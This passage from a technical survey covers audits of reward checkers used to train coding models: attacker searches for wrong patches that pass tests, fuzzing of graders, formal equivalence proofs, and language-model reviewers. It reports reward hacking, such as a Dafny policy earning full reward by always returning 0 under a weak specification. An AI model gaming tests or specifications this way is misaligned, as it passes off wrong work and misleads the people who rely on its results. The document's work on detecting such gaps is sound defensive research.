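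## Searching for wrong programs that pass, and checking rewarded training data

Most of the audits so far started from programs that a model wrote while trying to solve the task. An auditor can also have a model write wrong programs on purpose to find what a suite permits. This search gives the share of vulnerable tasks, meaning those whose suite accepts at least one of the wrong programs. Checking the rewarded rollouts in an existing training set shows what a model earned reward for, and gives the share of passes that are wrong. The two results can differ in either direction, because a suite may accept a wrong patch that no policy writes, and a policy may find one that the search missed. Rajan did both kinds of audit and revised the results heavily between June and November 2026.

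### Checking that the attacker's patches are wrong

The search covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, tried to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. Over three rounds, 25 of its patches passed, on 14 tasks. The June version of the paper therefore called 28.6% of the tasks vulnerable.

That figure assumed that every patch the attacker meant to be wrong was wrong. Rajan later compared all 25 passing patches with the gold patches. Five changed the same lines in the same way. A script ran the other 20 and their gold patches on model-written inputs, and two more behaved just like the gold patch. Seven of the 25 were therefore correct. On three tasks no other patch had passed, so the number of vulnerable tasks fell from 14 to 11, or 22.4% of all tasks. Comparing the text of the patches would have been enough to identify the correct patches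 on those three tasks.

Rajan's June search on R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks built from Python repositories, needs the same correction. Rajan reported that 4 of 16 tasks (25%) were vulnerable. On one of the four, the attacker's descriptions of its passing patches match what the gold patch does, so the rate is at most 19%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, still cites the older figures of 28.5% and 25.0%.

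Because a patch can differ from the gold patch without being wrong, Rajan also gives a narrower count of tasks where a passing patch differs on an input stated in the issue. For Sonnet 4, this count is 4 tasks (8.2%), while reading the patches gives 8 (16.3%). Most of the patches the reader called clearly wrong worked only for the names or values in the tests. The borderline ones usually handled the case in the issue but differed from the gold patch elsewhere.

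The narrow count probably misses some real errors, because it depends on which inputs the model tried and how it labelled them. Rajan's notes on one astropy patch describe a wrong result on an example from the issue, but the count leaves that task out. Including it would raise the share to 10.2%.

### Naming the attacker and repeating the run

For 57.8% of the same tasks, a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found passing patches that differ from the gold patch. The rate was 21.8% counting only inputs that the issue states. Part of the increase came from Rajan showing Sonnet 5.5 thirty lines of each gold patch, and without them the 57.8% fell to 32.0%. A policy in training doesn't see the gold patch, so 32.0% is the better guide to what it might find in a few attempts. But a policy makes many more attempts over a whole training run, and the reward reinforces whatever passes. Gupta and Joshi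 warn that rates measured on fixed outputs may be too low for a policy that keeps changing, though they add that nobody has measured this directly.

Even without the excerpt, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches were copies of the gold patch. Sonnet 5.5 may have memorised them, or the correct fix may have been the shortest way to pass. An auditor who doesn't compare passing patches with the gold patch would count these copies as wrong.

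Chance also affects the result. The three runs behind the 57.8% succeeded on partly different tasks, so the same attacker succeeds on about 57% of tasks in one run and on 71% in at least one of three runs. Anyone publishing a rate needs to state the attacker, what it could see, and the number of attempts and runs. For instance, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) names the three models used to find that 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks (16%) were vulnerable.

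The estimate also depends on the rule for confirming that a patch is wrong. On several newer benchmarks, Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 one attempt per task without the tests and one with them. Rajan counted a passing patch as wrong only if it failed an additional test that the reference passed. By this rule, 23 of 100 tasks on SWE-bench Pro V2 were vulnerable. Another 35 had a passing patch whose correctness stayed undetermined, so the share that this attacker could exploit lies between 23% and 58%. On version 1.1 of DeepSWE, 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%) were vulnerable.

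### Searching a whole training set

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger search on tasks meant for reinforcement learning. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, read each issue with its gold patch and tests. It then wrote wrong patches that someone might plausibly write from the issue alone, such as a fix that handles the reported case but not the general one. The scorer that computes the training reward graded every patch.

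| Dataset | Tasks searched | Vulnerable tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 986 | 28.1% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 1,155 | 21.8% |
| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 3,210 | 35.5% |
| All | 17,861 | 5,351 | 30.0% |

On one image-processing task, the only test that counted towards the reward called the repaired function and ignored its result, so a patch could pass with completely wrong output. Scale-SWE has the highest share even though its builders wrote each issue from the tests. That ensures the issue mentions what the tests check, but it doesn't make wrong patches fail.

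Liu and colleagues call the 30.0% a lower bound, since the model may have missed wrong patches that would pass. The bound holds only if the patches it did find are wrong. Running them showed that they pass, but the model alone judged that they don't solve the issue. When the same model was later used to strengthen the 5,351 suites, it classified 281 of them as not weak, which would lower the share to 28.4%. But the count also leaves out 307 tasks that had both weak tests and an inadequate gold patch.

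The model also wrote correct patches that differed from the gold patch, and it flagged the tests as too restrictive on 3,143 tasks (17.6%). Liu and colleagues point out that searching only for weak suites would create an incentive to call every suite weak.

### Fuzzing the checker itself

Some false positives come from the checker, the program that reads the answers and assigns the reward. An auditor can look for them by fuzzing, which means running the checker on many generated answers whose correctness the auditor already knows. Ray made wrong answers by applying fixed kinds of change, such as a wrong function name or a missed edge case, and ran each one through a strict checker and one with deliberate bugs.

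Over ten runs with 100 wrong programs each, the buggy code checker had a false-positive rate of 55.7%. The rate was 83.2% for a mathematics checker and 86.9% for a checker of tool calls in JSON, a structured text format. These percentages depend on the bugs Ray put in and on the mix of wrong answers, so they are weak evidence about checkers in real use. The strict checkers accepted none of the wrong answers, but that result also applies only to the generated cases.

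The method is more useful for finding which errors each repair removes. Ray's buggy code checker accepted printed text as if the function had returned it. Fixing this alone reduced the number of accepted wrong programs from 55 in 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests alone reduced it to zero.

Ray also tried existing open-source checkers. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value but did not present it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the task requires. Another library, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. The result therefore doesn't show whether it would reject a well-formed call with wrong values, and a fuzzing report should count parsing failures separately.

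Rajan used a related method on 40 scientific tasks, where the grader checks outputs such as fitted parameters. A script corrupted the reference outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted an output that was clearly wrong, and none of the model-based attacks had fooled those five. Corrupting a correct output reveals tolerances that are too wide and fields that the grader never checks, which an attacker looking for an easier way to earn the reward may miss.

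### What rewarded rollouts contain

A vulnerable task matters most if a policy is rewarded for wrong patches on it. Rajan therefore examined data from SWE-smith, a collection of repository tasks used to train the open agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. Every patch in this data had passed its tests.

| Step | Patches left | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches extracted from the trajectories | 3,973 | |
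| Text differs from the gold patch | 3,693 | |
| Comparison with the gold patch gave a usable result | 873 | 100% |
| Behaves differently on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Model reviewers judged it a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Discarding differences on inputs that the issue doesn't mention removes 361 of the 873 patches, the largest drop of any step. Many of these patches presumably make harmless choices that the issue leaves open. The reviewers then cleared 109 of the 169 that remained. Final rates ranged from 6.4% under the strictest model review, which found about 56 wrong patches, to 10.5% under the least strict, which found about 92.

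Rajan calls such counts lower bounds. A comparison can miss an input on which the patch fails, and nobody reviewed the patches that differed only outside the issue. But models made all the final judgements, and if they marked some correct patches as wrong, the true rate could be below 6.9%.

A second pass over the rest of the data raised the number of wrong fixes to 324 among 5,016 trajectories, or 6.5%. For 290 of them, Rajan has a new test that the reference passes and the patch fails. These tests make the findings easy to reproduce, but whether each difference is an error still depends on how the reviewers read the issue.

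Among patches in training data from R2E-Gym, again excluding those identical to the gold patch, 16.7% differed from the gold patch on an input from the issue and 5.4% were wrong fixes. The 5.4% is far below the 28.1% of R2E-Gym tasks that Liu and colleagues found vulnerable, but the two figures are compatible because an agent can earn reward mostly for correct patches even when many of its tasks would also accept a wrong one.

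The 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces is lower still. Seven of the nine wrong patches fixed only part of the problem or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes in the same pull request, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the reward. The audit made only two quick comparisons of each rollout with the reference and cost $2.51 in total, so a more thorough audit would probably find more wrong patches. The three datasets can't be ranked by these rates because Rajan sampled the rollouts differently and the agents differed.

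### Two very different rates for DeepSWE

Public leaderboards provide another set of patches from models that were trying to solve the tasks. Rajan's rate of 0.9% for DeepSWE 1.1 comes from such patches, but *TestJack* reported a rate of 43.5% for DeepSWE 1.0.

The gap probably comes mostly from the final judgement of whether a patch is wrong. Before any review, 40% of Rajan's patches differed from the reference on a stated requirement, so the two audits may have found a similar amount of differing behaviour but classified different shares of it as wrong. Rajan's strictest review confirmed 12 patches as wrong and left 15 uncertain. Counting the uncertain ones as wrong gives a rate of 2.0%, still far below *TestJack*'s.

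Rajan's choice of tasks also lowers the rate. The leaderboard audit covered 103 tasks because it left out those already fixed or excluded. The earlier search covered 112 tasks and found 9 vulnerable, so the missing tasks appear to be the ones with known weak tests. Other passing patches also failed further testing. Rajan wrote new tests for the 8 tasks with a confirmed wrong patch and ran them on all 437 passing patches from every model on the leaderboard. The tests rejected 31 patches, 19 of which have not been reviewed.

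### Do higher pass rates confirm the search?

If weak tests accept wrong patches, models should pass vulnerable tasks more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan tested this on 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. In June, the pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on tasks flagged as vulnerable, after adjusting for human developers' difficulty ratings, and the difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

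This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks were easier for some other reason, nearly every submission would show the same gap. A better test is to flag tasks at random many times and see how often a gap this large appears. It appeared 8% of the time. Removing the three tasks that only correct fixes had passed lowered the gap to 7.6 points.

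Sonnet 5.5's flags did much better at first. Submissions passed the 28 tasks it flagged as vulnerable 28.6 percentage points more often than the other tasks, and random flags reached that gap in at most 1 of 2,000 draws. But an attacker can expose a weak suite only if it can get some patch to pass.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose no model can pass 10 of 20 tasks, perhaps because their tests require something the issue doesn't mention. On each of the other 10, every model submits a correct patch 60% of the time. An attacker finds wrong patches that pass on 8 of those 10. The average pass rate is then 60% on those 8 vulnerable tasks and 10% on the remaining 12, a gap of 50 points, even though no model passed a task with a wrong patch.

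Rajan's data show a similar pattern. Sonnet 5.5 got at least one patch, correct or wrong, to pass on 32 tasks, including all 28 vulnerable ones. Flagging all 32 gives a gap of 27.1 points, almost as large as before. The vulnerable tasks no longer stood out clearly from randomly flagged tasks matched on whether the attacker could pass them (*p* = 0.09).

Pooling the three runs makes the evidence somewhat stronger. The 29 tasks that were vulnerable in at least two runs have a gap of 30.9 points, with *p* = 0.014 after the same matching. But 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker could pass in at least one run were vulnerable, which leaves only four passable tasks that were not vulnerable for comparison. Weak tests may well raise pass rates a little, but an auditor would have to check the patches to find out whether the individual flags are right.

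Liu and colleagues tested their own flags more directly by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 4,889 of the vulnerable tasks, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. The model trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of a held-out set from SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps, while the one trained with the original tests solved at most 55.5% during its first 350.

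This suggests the search found a real weakness in the tests, although rejecting wrong patches may not be the only reason for the improvement. Training stopped using a task once all eight rollouts in a group had passed it. By step 250, this rule had removed 41% of tasks under the original tests but only 29% under the strengthened ones, so the model trained with the strengthened tests also had more tasks left to learn from.

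## Proving or refuting equivalence

Running a program on more inputs can expose a bug, but it can't rule one out unless it covers every input. A formal equivalence check can rule out bugs without running the program on each input. It tries to prove that a passing program and the reference solution return the same result on every input, or on every input up to a chosen size.

Suppose a task asks for the absolute value of a 32-bit integer, or the largest 32-bit integer if the true value doesn't fit. The policy answers in Java:

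```java
static int abs(int x) { return x < 0 ? -x : x; }
```

The smallest 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648 and the largest is 2,147,483,647. Negating the smallest one overflows, so the function returns it unchanged. The function is correct on all of the other 4.3 billion inputs. A million uniform random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of including the bad input.

A formal check finds it in four steps:

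1. Translate both programs into logical formulas over the same 32 input bits.
2. Add the condition that the two results differ.
3. Give the formulas to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.
4. Run both programs on any input that the solver returns.

With Z3, a widely used solver, the first three steps take a few lines of Python:

```python
from z3 import BitVec, If, solve

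x = BitVec("x", 32)
passing = If(x < 0, -x, x)
reference = If(x == -2**31, 2**31 - 1, passing)
solve(passing != reference)    # [x = 2147483648]
```

Z3 prints the 32 bits as an unsigned number, but Java reads them as the signed number −2,147,483,648. The solver doesn't need to try billions of values, because the two formulas can only differ where the reference's special case applies. A fast computer could also try every 32-bit input, but two such inputs have about 18 billion billion possible pairs of values. A solver can often still handle that case.

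| Solver's answer | What it means |
|---|---|
| No such input exists | The programs are equivalent within the range checked |
| An input | A likely counterexample, to be confirmed by running both programs |
| Timeout, or code the tool can't translate | Unresolved |

A proof of equivalence shows only that the program is as correct as the reference. If the check finds a difference instead, that difference still needs the same judgement as one found by differential testing.

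The translation also has to follow the programming language exactly. If it treated Java's integers as unlimited, −*x* would be positive for every negative *x*, and the overflow would disappear from the formulas. Step 4 catches translation errors that create a false difference, but not those that hide a real one.

### Why no tool can handle every program

No tool can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Suppose program A returns 0 for every number *n*, and program B runs some third program for *n* steps, then returns 1 if it has finished and 0 if it hasn't. A and B are equivalent exactly when the third program never finishes. A tool that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

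Practical tools restrict the problem. Fixed-width integers leave only finitely many inputs. A bounded checker such as CBMC, which works on C programs, copies each loop body a set number of times and ignores longer runs. Combinational circuits have no loops or memory, so they translate directly into logic. For database queries, a tool can support only part of SQL and consider only small tables. Even with these restrictions, the search can take too long. For example, multiplying wide numbers is notoriously hard for solvers.

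### Database queries

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applies bounded checking to text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. The usual grader runs the model's query and a human-written reference query on one fixed database and compares the rows they return. Queries that aren't equivalent can return the same rows on that database by chance. SpotIt uses a solver to search for another database on which the results differ, starting with at most one row per table and raising the limit up to five. It then runs both queries on the database the solver finds. These runs confirmed between 93% and 96% of the solver's counterexamples.

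The test covered 1,533 questions from the BIRD benchmark and queries from ten text-to-SQL methods. SpotIt also ran the other methods' queries on each database it found. Accuracy fell by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points, which means 15% to 21% of the queries that had passed were not equivalent to the reference. For CSC-32B, the method with the highest official score, 207 of the 1,094 queries that had passed (19%) were not equivalent.

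Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of CSC-32B's 207 differing queries and attributed 64% of the differences to a wrong reference, 26% to the model's query, and 10% to an ambiguous question. If the 26% holds for all 207, about 5% of the passing queries were wrong, not 19%. With only 50 inspected, the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 7.5%. The 5% estimate may also be too low, because a query that differs from a wrong reference can be wrong too, and one that is equivalent to a wrong reference certainly is.

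One question is to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query was meant to exclude two normal values, "-" and "+-", but its condition, `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, excludes only "-" because SQL reads the second string on its own as false. All ten methods produced queries that differ from this reference. On 36 questions, every method's query passed the official test, but SpotIt could distinguish it from the reference. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a faulty reference in 31 of these cases, an ambiguous question in 3 and a real model error in 2. When the queries from independent methods all differ from a reference, an auditor should check the reference first.

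The limit of five rows seems adequate for BIRD, since the search found few new differences beyond three rows. But some errors only show up in larger tables. A query for the ninth-highest salary and one for the tenth-highest both return nothing on a table of five employees, so the check would treat them as equivalent.

### Circuits

Chip designers have long used equivalence checks, because a circuit works on a fixed number of bits. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis et al., 2025) uses the standard construction, called a miter, which feeds the same inputs to both circuits and combines their outputs into a single signal that stays high as long as every pair of outputs agrees. A solver then looks for an input that drives the signal low. If the circuits have memory, the tool must also show that agreement in one clock cycle leads to agreement in the next. Ghorab and colleagues did this for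 up to 30 cycles and warn that bugs that take longer to appear may go undetected.

The phrase "equivalence checking" can also refer to testing on random inputs, which is much weaker than proof. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write circuits in Verilog, a hardware description language. A circuit earned the reward if it was "equivalent" to the reference, but the checker only simulated both circuits on random inputs and compared their outputs. It ran 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs for a combinational circuit, and usually 200 sequences of 500 clock cycles for a circuit with memory.

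Even this large differential test would have only about a 0.002% chance of finding the absolute-value bug. Similarly, a test that runs for 500 cycles after a reset is too short to check that a counter returns to zero after 1,024 cycles, as it should.

Zhu and colleagues measured both kinds of error. When they compared each reference circuit with itself, the checker wrongly reported a difference in 0.3% of cases. They also had a language model insert subtle errors into circuits with memory. The checker caught 65% of these, compared with 40% for a testbench (the hardware equivalent of a test suite) written by the model. The other 35% would have earned the reward, but this is a false-positive rate for inserted errors, not for a policy's own mistakes. Some of the changes may also have left the circuit's behaviour unchanged, in which case the checker was right to accept the circuit.

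A better measurement takes circuits that passed a testbench and checks them formally. The research proposal *Ask the model k times* (Khosh Solat, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) quotes one such measurement from the RealBench benchmark, in which 44.2% of the GPT-4 Turbo circuits passing the RTLLM v2 testbenches failed formal verification. The proposal also describes an air-quality module for which two different circuits passed the official testbench. One of them skips a comparison, so it can pick the wrong minimum of three readings. The testbench tries 3 of 16.7 million possible inputs, and a solver found an input on which this circuit outputs 355 instead of 354.

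*NotSoTiny* seems to show an even larger gap, but much of it may have causes other than weak tests. Between 95% and 97% of the syntactically valid designs passed the projects' own testbenches. The best model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote valid Verilog 86.8% of the time and a provably equivalent design 23.4% of the time, so only about 27% of its valid designs were proved equivalent. The remaining 73% includes both refuted and unresolved designs. The models also had to infer a missing module from the rest of the design, with no description of what it should do, so a module could differ from the reference and still be reasonable. Still, the testbenches were certainly weak, since half of them contained at most one assertion.

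At least one training method, *EARL* (2025), includes a formal check in the reward. A design that doesn't compile gets nothing, one with the right inputs and outputs gets part of the reward, and only one that passes an equivalence check against the reference can get the maximum. But *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) calls the use of language models in equivalence checking "relatively immature".

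A solver can also compare a model's answers with one another when there is no reference. Khosh Solat and colleagues took eight answers per problem from a small model. On 63 of the 66 problems with at least one wrong answer, the solver proved that some answers differed. On the other three, all eight answers were wrong in the same way. This detection rate is much higher than the roughly two thirds that Valentin and colleagues got by running Python programs on generated inputs, although the models and tasks also differ. Khosh Solat and colleagues did not filter the answers with tests first, so the detection rate may be lower for programs that pass tests.

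### Proofs against a written specification

A proof doesn't need a reference program if someone has stated in logic what the output must satisfy. In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, the programmer writes conditions on the inputs and outputs, and a solver tries to prove that the code always meets them. In Lean, a proof assistant, a person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may still describe the wrong problem, and a weak specification accepts wrong programs just as a weak test suite does.

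Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, saw a policy exploit this. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny versions of APPS problems. A verified program earned 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but some of the rewarded programs were wrong. One task about packing cowbells required only this of the result:

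```dafny
ensures result >= 0
```

The model earned the full reward by always returning 0. In another task, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program is correct, so it isn't a false positive, but the model had little to learn from writing it.

Tan looked closely at only five tasks, which is too few to estimate a rate. A later filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 Dafny tasks, using a model's scores for how faithful, revealing and difficult each one was. Since the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, the number removed doesn't show how many had weak specifications.

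An auditor can test a specification with wrong answers. *SpecRL* (2026) takes a correct input and output, changes the output, and checks whether the specification still accepts the pair. A sorting specification that requires only increasing order would accept "1, 2, 3" as the sorted version of "9, 4, 7". Also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input fixes this.

On simple tasks, weak specifications may be less common. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote specifications for HumanEval problems. A model proved that 107 of these accept every correct test output. Given ten wrong outputs per problem, it did not prove that any of the 107 accepts a wrong one. This evidence is limited because the model attempted that proof only when it first judged that the specification accepted the wrong output.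 It also proved all the correct cases for only 30% of the specifications that experts had written, so the 107 may be mostly the easy ones.

The risk is greater when the policy also writes the specification. In *VerifyThisBench*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to write a specification, a program and a proof from a plain-language description. Of the results that passed the verifier, the models themselves judged only about 43% to match the task. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues describe judging specifications as the main obstacle to progress. Their score requires a proof that the specification and code are equivalent. This would rule out the cowbell program, which returns one value where the specification allows infinitely many, but it would not rule out a specification and a program that misread the task in the same way.

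Other formal tools only detect particular faults. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested multithreaded Java programs with the model checker Java PathFinder, which explores the orders in which threads can take turns, up to a limit on depth and time. It reports crashes, deadlocks and conflicting access to shared data, but it doesn't check whether the program computes the right answer.

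The checker accepted 829 programs. Two of the researchers read 115 of them and confirmed 106. Four of the other nine passed the wrong variables, two had threads that never interacted, two didn't end their threads properly, and one had incomplete classes. So 7.8% of the sample was wrong, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. The sample had to include every model and every problem, so it probably overrepresented weak models and hard problems, and the rate among all 829 programs may be lower.

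### Programs the tool cannot resolve

Suppose a formal check of 200 passing programs proves 130 equivalent to the reference, refutes 20 and leaves 50 unresolved. Excluding the unresolved programs gives 20 wrong out of 150, or 13%. This may be too low, because solvers tend to time out on long programs with complicated loops, and these programs may also contain more bugs. If the reference is right and every refuted program is wrong, the share of passing programs that are wrong lies between 10% (20 of 200) and 35% (70 of 200).

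Published studies treat unresolved programs in opposite ways. SpotIt counts a query as correct if it can't translate the query or runs out of time. CONCUR counts 81 programs as failures because the model checker broke down or ran out of resources. On BIRD, the choice makes little difference because SpotIt could translate 94% to 97% of the passing queries. On Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, it could translate only 61% of one model's passing queries and 51% of another's. The first model had 46 passing queries, of which 16 differed from the reference and about 18 couldn't be translated. The share that differ is therefore between 35% and about 74%.

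The tool can also determine which tasks enter the study. Ghorab and colleagues started with 3,062 tasks and ran their script on each reference circuit and an exact copy of it. They kept the 1,114 tasks on which the script could prove the two equivalent. Dropping the others was sensible, since the script would have failed correct answers too, but the results describe only the 36% of tasks the script could handle. Huang and colleagues similarly limited the number of threads and left out problems that need external libraries.

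Published formal checks of general-purpose training data are hard to find. Rajan, for example, checked every stage of the audits of repository tasks by running code. A repository patch may call dozens of libraries, read files and depend on objects created elsewhere, and a formal tool would need a logical model of all of them. Formal checking is more realistic for short functions on integers or small lists. An auditor could check those formally, use tests or readers for the rest, and report the two groups separately, because a low false-positive rate on short functions is weak evidence of a low rate on repository patches.

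## Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the repository patches that formal tools can't translate, and it works much faster than a person. Many of the audits above use one to dismiss harmless differences, check a new test or give the final verdict. Its reliability depends partly on what information it is given.

| Form of review | What the model gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
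| Reading alone | The task statement, the program and perhaps nearby code | It has to predict what the code does |
| Reading with the reference | The same, plus the reference solution | It may reject a valid alternative, or miss an error that the reference shares |
| Writing a counterexample | The same as either form above, and its script gets run | Some real errors have no script that shows them |
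| Panel | Any of these, for several models | The models may make the same mistakes |

Many model judges compare two answers and pick the better one, which Fiedler calls preference evaluation. An audit needs a separate verdict on each program, because both programs in a pair may be wrong.

### Too lenient or too strict

A program that has passed a test suite usually looks reasonable, and its remaining bugs are less obvious. A judge that relies on how plausible the code looks will accept many of these buggy programs. But many models have the opposite fault of rejecting correct programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models to judge, without running any tests, whether programs met their requirements. The models rejected a substantial share of the correct programs, and more elaborate prompts made this much worse. They accepted buggy programs less often, though still often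 enough to matter.

Newer models vary widely in strictness. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy Verilog circuits. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct circuits, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

That range of false-alarm rates would make an uncorrected audit unreliable. If 10% of passing programs are wrong, a judge that catches 97% of those and rejects 2% of correct programs flags 11.5% of all passes. If it rejects 59% of correct programs instead, it flags 63%. The 97% catch rate is probably too high for programs that have already passed a test suite.

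Some causes of these errors are known. According to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, one earlier study found that a model faulted code for lacking unnecessary error handling, and another found that superficial features of the code changed the verdict. Models that reason before answering do better. An auditor can also remove some of the superficial cues by stripping comments and reformatting every program before the review.

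Showing reviewers a reference solution (the gold patch) can also bias them. Rajan's reviewers see the gold patch, while the SWE-Gym reviewers don't. Neither audit labelled the same patches both ways, so the size of this effect on models is unknown. A written rule can limit the bias. In the R2E-Gym data, for example, Rajan reports that the reviewers dismissed differences that came only from extras in the gold patch.

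Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three small models judged the same set of wrong programs and accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of them. With independent errors, about 7% of the programs would have been accepted by all three models, but the actual share was 16.4%.

### Judging the errors of stronger models

A bigger concern for reinforcement learning is that a judge may catch a weak model's errors but miss a strong model's. Zhang tested this on MBPP with judges that read the programs without running them. Each judge's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false positive as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct program. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

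| Who wrote the programs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging | MiMo-v2.5-Pro judging | GPT-5.6 judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

All three judges did well on the small models' programs and much worse on the two larger models' programs. DeepSeek and MiMo were no better at judging each other's errors than their own. On DeepSeek's programs, MiMo scored 0.025 lower as a judge than DeepSeek did, with an interval from 0.090 lower to 0.040 higher. This result neither establishes nor rules out that models find their own errors especially hard to judge.

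The individual verdicts behind these scores show that a judge's total can mislead. When DeepSeek judged its own passing programs, it rated 64 of the 217 false positives and 175 of the 1,225 correct programs as less than 50% likely to be correct. Counting those programs as flagged gives an estimated false-positive share of 16.6%, close to the labelled 15.0%, but nearly three quarters of the flagged programs are correct. MiMo flagged only 4.2% of its own passing programs, although 13.6% were labelled wrong.

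The judges' poor results on strong models' code may be partly due to the labels. For the small models, Zhang used only false positives that the manual rules had confirmed as wrong code. If the labels for the larger models come straight from the extra tests, some of the "wrong" programs are probably correct. In Zhang's review of the small model's rewarded programs, only about half of the failures on the extra tests were real bugs. If the same were true for the larger models, even a perfect judge would score about 0.75, because it could do no better than chance on the mislabelled half.

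Some of the extra tests may be faulty. About 15% of DeepSeek's passing programs failed them, roughly the same share as for Zhang's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which would be odd if all the failures were real bugs. On 47 of the 65 tasks where DeepSeek had a false positive, all of its passing programs were false positives. DeepSeek may have consistently misread those tasks, but faulty tests would produce the same pattern.

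This clustering also limits what the scores measure. For 85% of DeepSeek's false positives and 78% of MiMo's, there was no correct program by the same model on the same task for comparison. The judges may therefore have recognised tasks with weak tests rather than wrong programs. GPT-5.6's results on the two larger models come from a single session, and it had previously reviewed Zhang's code repository, which may have raised its scores. The experiment covers only two authors and one set of short exercises, so it is weak evidence about other models. But Zhang also cites earlier work on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions in which judges found stronger models' errors harder to detect, so the concern doesn't rest on this experiment alone.

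Zhang also told the judges which model had written the code, sometimes falsely. When told that the code was its own, DeepSeek became relatively harsher on false positives it had actually written and relatively more lenient on MiMo's. The first change was within the margin of error, but the difference between the two changes was not. The labels had no detectable effect on MiMo's judgments. Earlier studies disagree on whether judges favour their own output, so using a judge from a different family is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee unbiased judgments.

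### The SWE-Gym-Verified labels

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach to unreliable verdicts in SWE-Gym-Verified, their November 2026 audit of the SWE-Gym training tasks. They required two model families to call a patch wrong, and then required a script that shows the error. The procedure had these steps:

1. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, made eight attempts at each of 512 tasks. Its passing attempts contained 1,854 distinct patches, on 432 tasks.
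2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately labelled each patch correct, incorrect or uncertain. They saw the task statement, relevant code and the patch, but not the tests or the gold patch.
3. For each "incorrect" label, the model also wrote scripts meant to expose the error.
4. The auditors ran the scripts on the original code, the gold patch and the candidate patch.
5. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models called it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the original code and the gold patch but a different output on the candidate.

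The last condition means that the rule catches only regressions, where a patch breaks something that used to work:

| Original code | Gold patch | Candidate | What the script shows | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | The candidate changed behaviour that the gold patch kept | Yes |
| A | B | A | The candidate left the reported bug in place | No |
| A | B | C | The candidate changed the behaviour in another way | No |

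The restriction makes the evidence stronger, because a fix rarely needs to change behaviour that the gold patch left alone. But it also means that an incomplete fix can never count as a false positive, even if a script shows that the bug is still there. This could exclude many false positives. When people reviewed the patches that PatchDiff had flagged on SWE-bench Verified, only half of the wrong ones had broken something else.

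The measured share depends heavily on which labels count:

| Rule | Patches | Share of 1,854 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT calls it incorrect | 1,088 | 58.7% |
| Claude calls it incorrect | 705 | 38.0% |
| Either calls it incorrect | 1,137 | 61.3% |
| Both call it incorrect | 656 | 35.4% |
| Both do, and a script confirms a regression | 484 | 26.1% |

An audit with only one of the two judges would have reported either 38% or 59%. The kappa between the judges was 0.50, compared with 0.80 when models from the same families judged which tasks had a test that might reject correct fixes.

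Another 37.3% of the patches, about 690, stayed undetermined. Both models labeled 172 of these incorrect, but without a script that met the condition. Another 481 were labeled incorrect by only one model, and the other 40 or so had at least one "uncertain" label. Both models labeled the remaining 36.6% of the patches correct.

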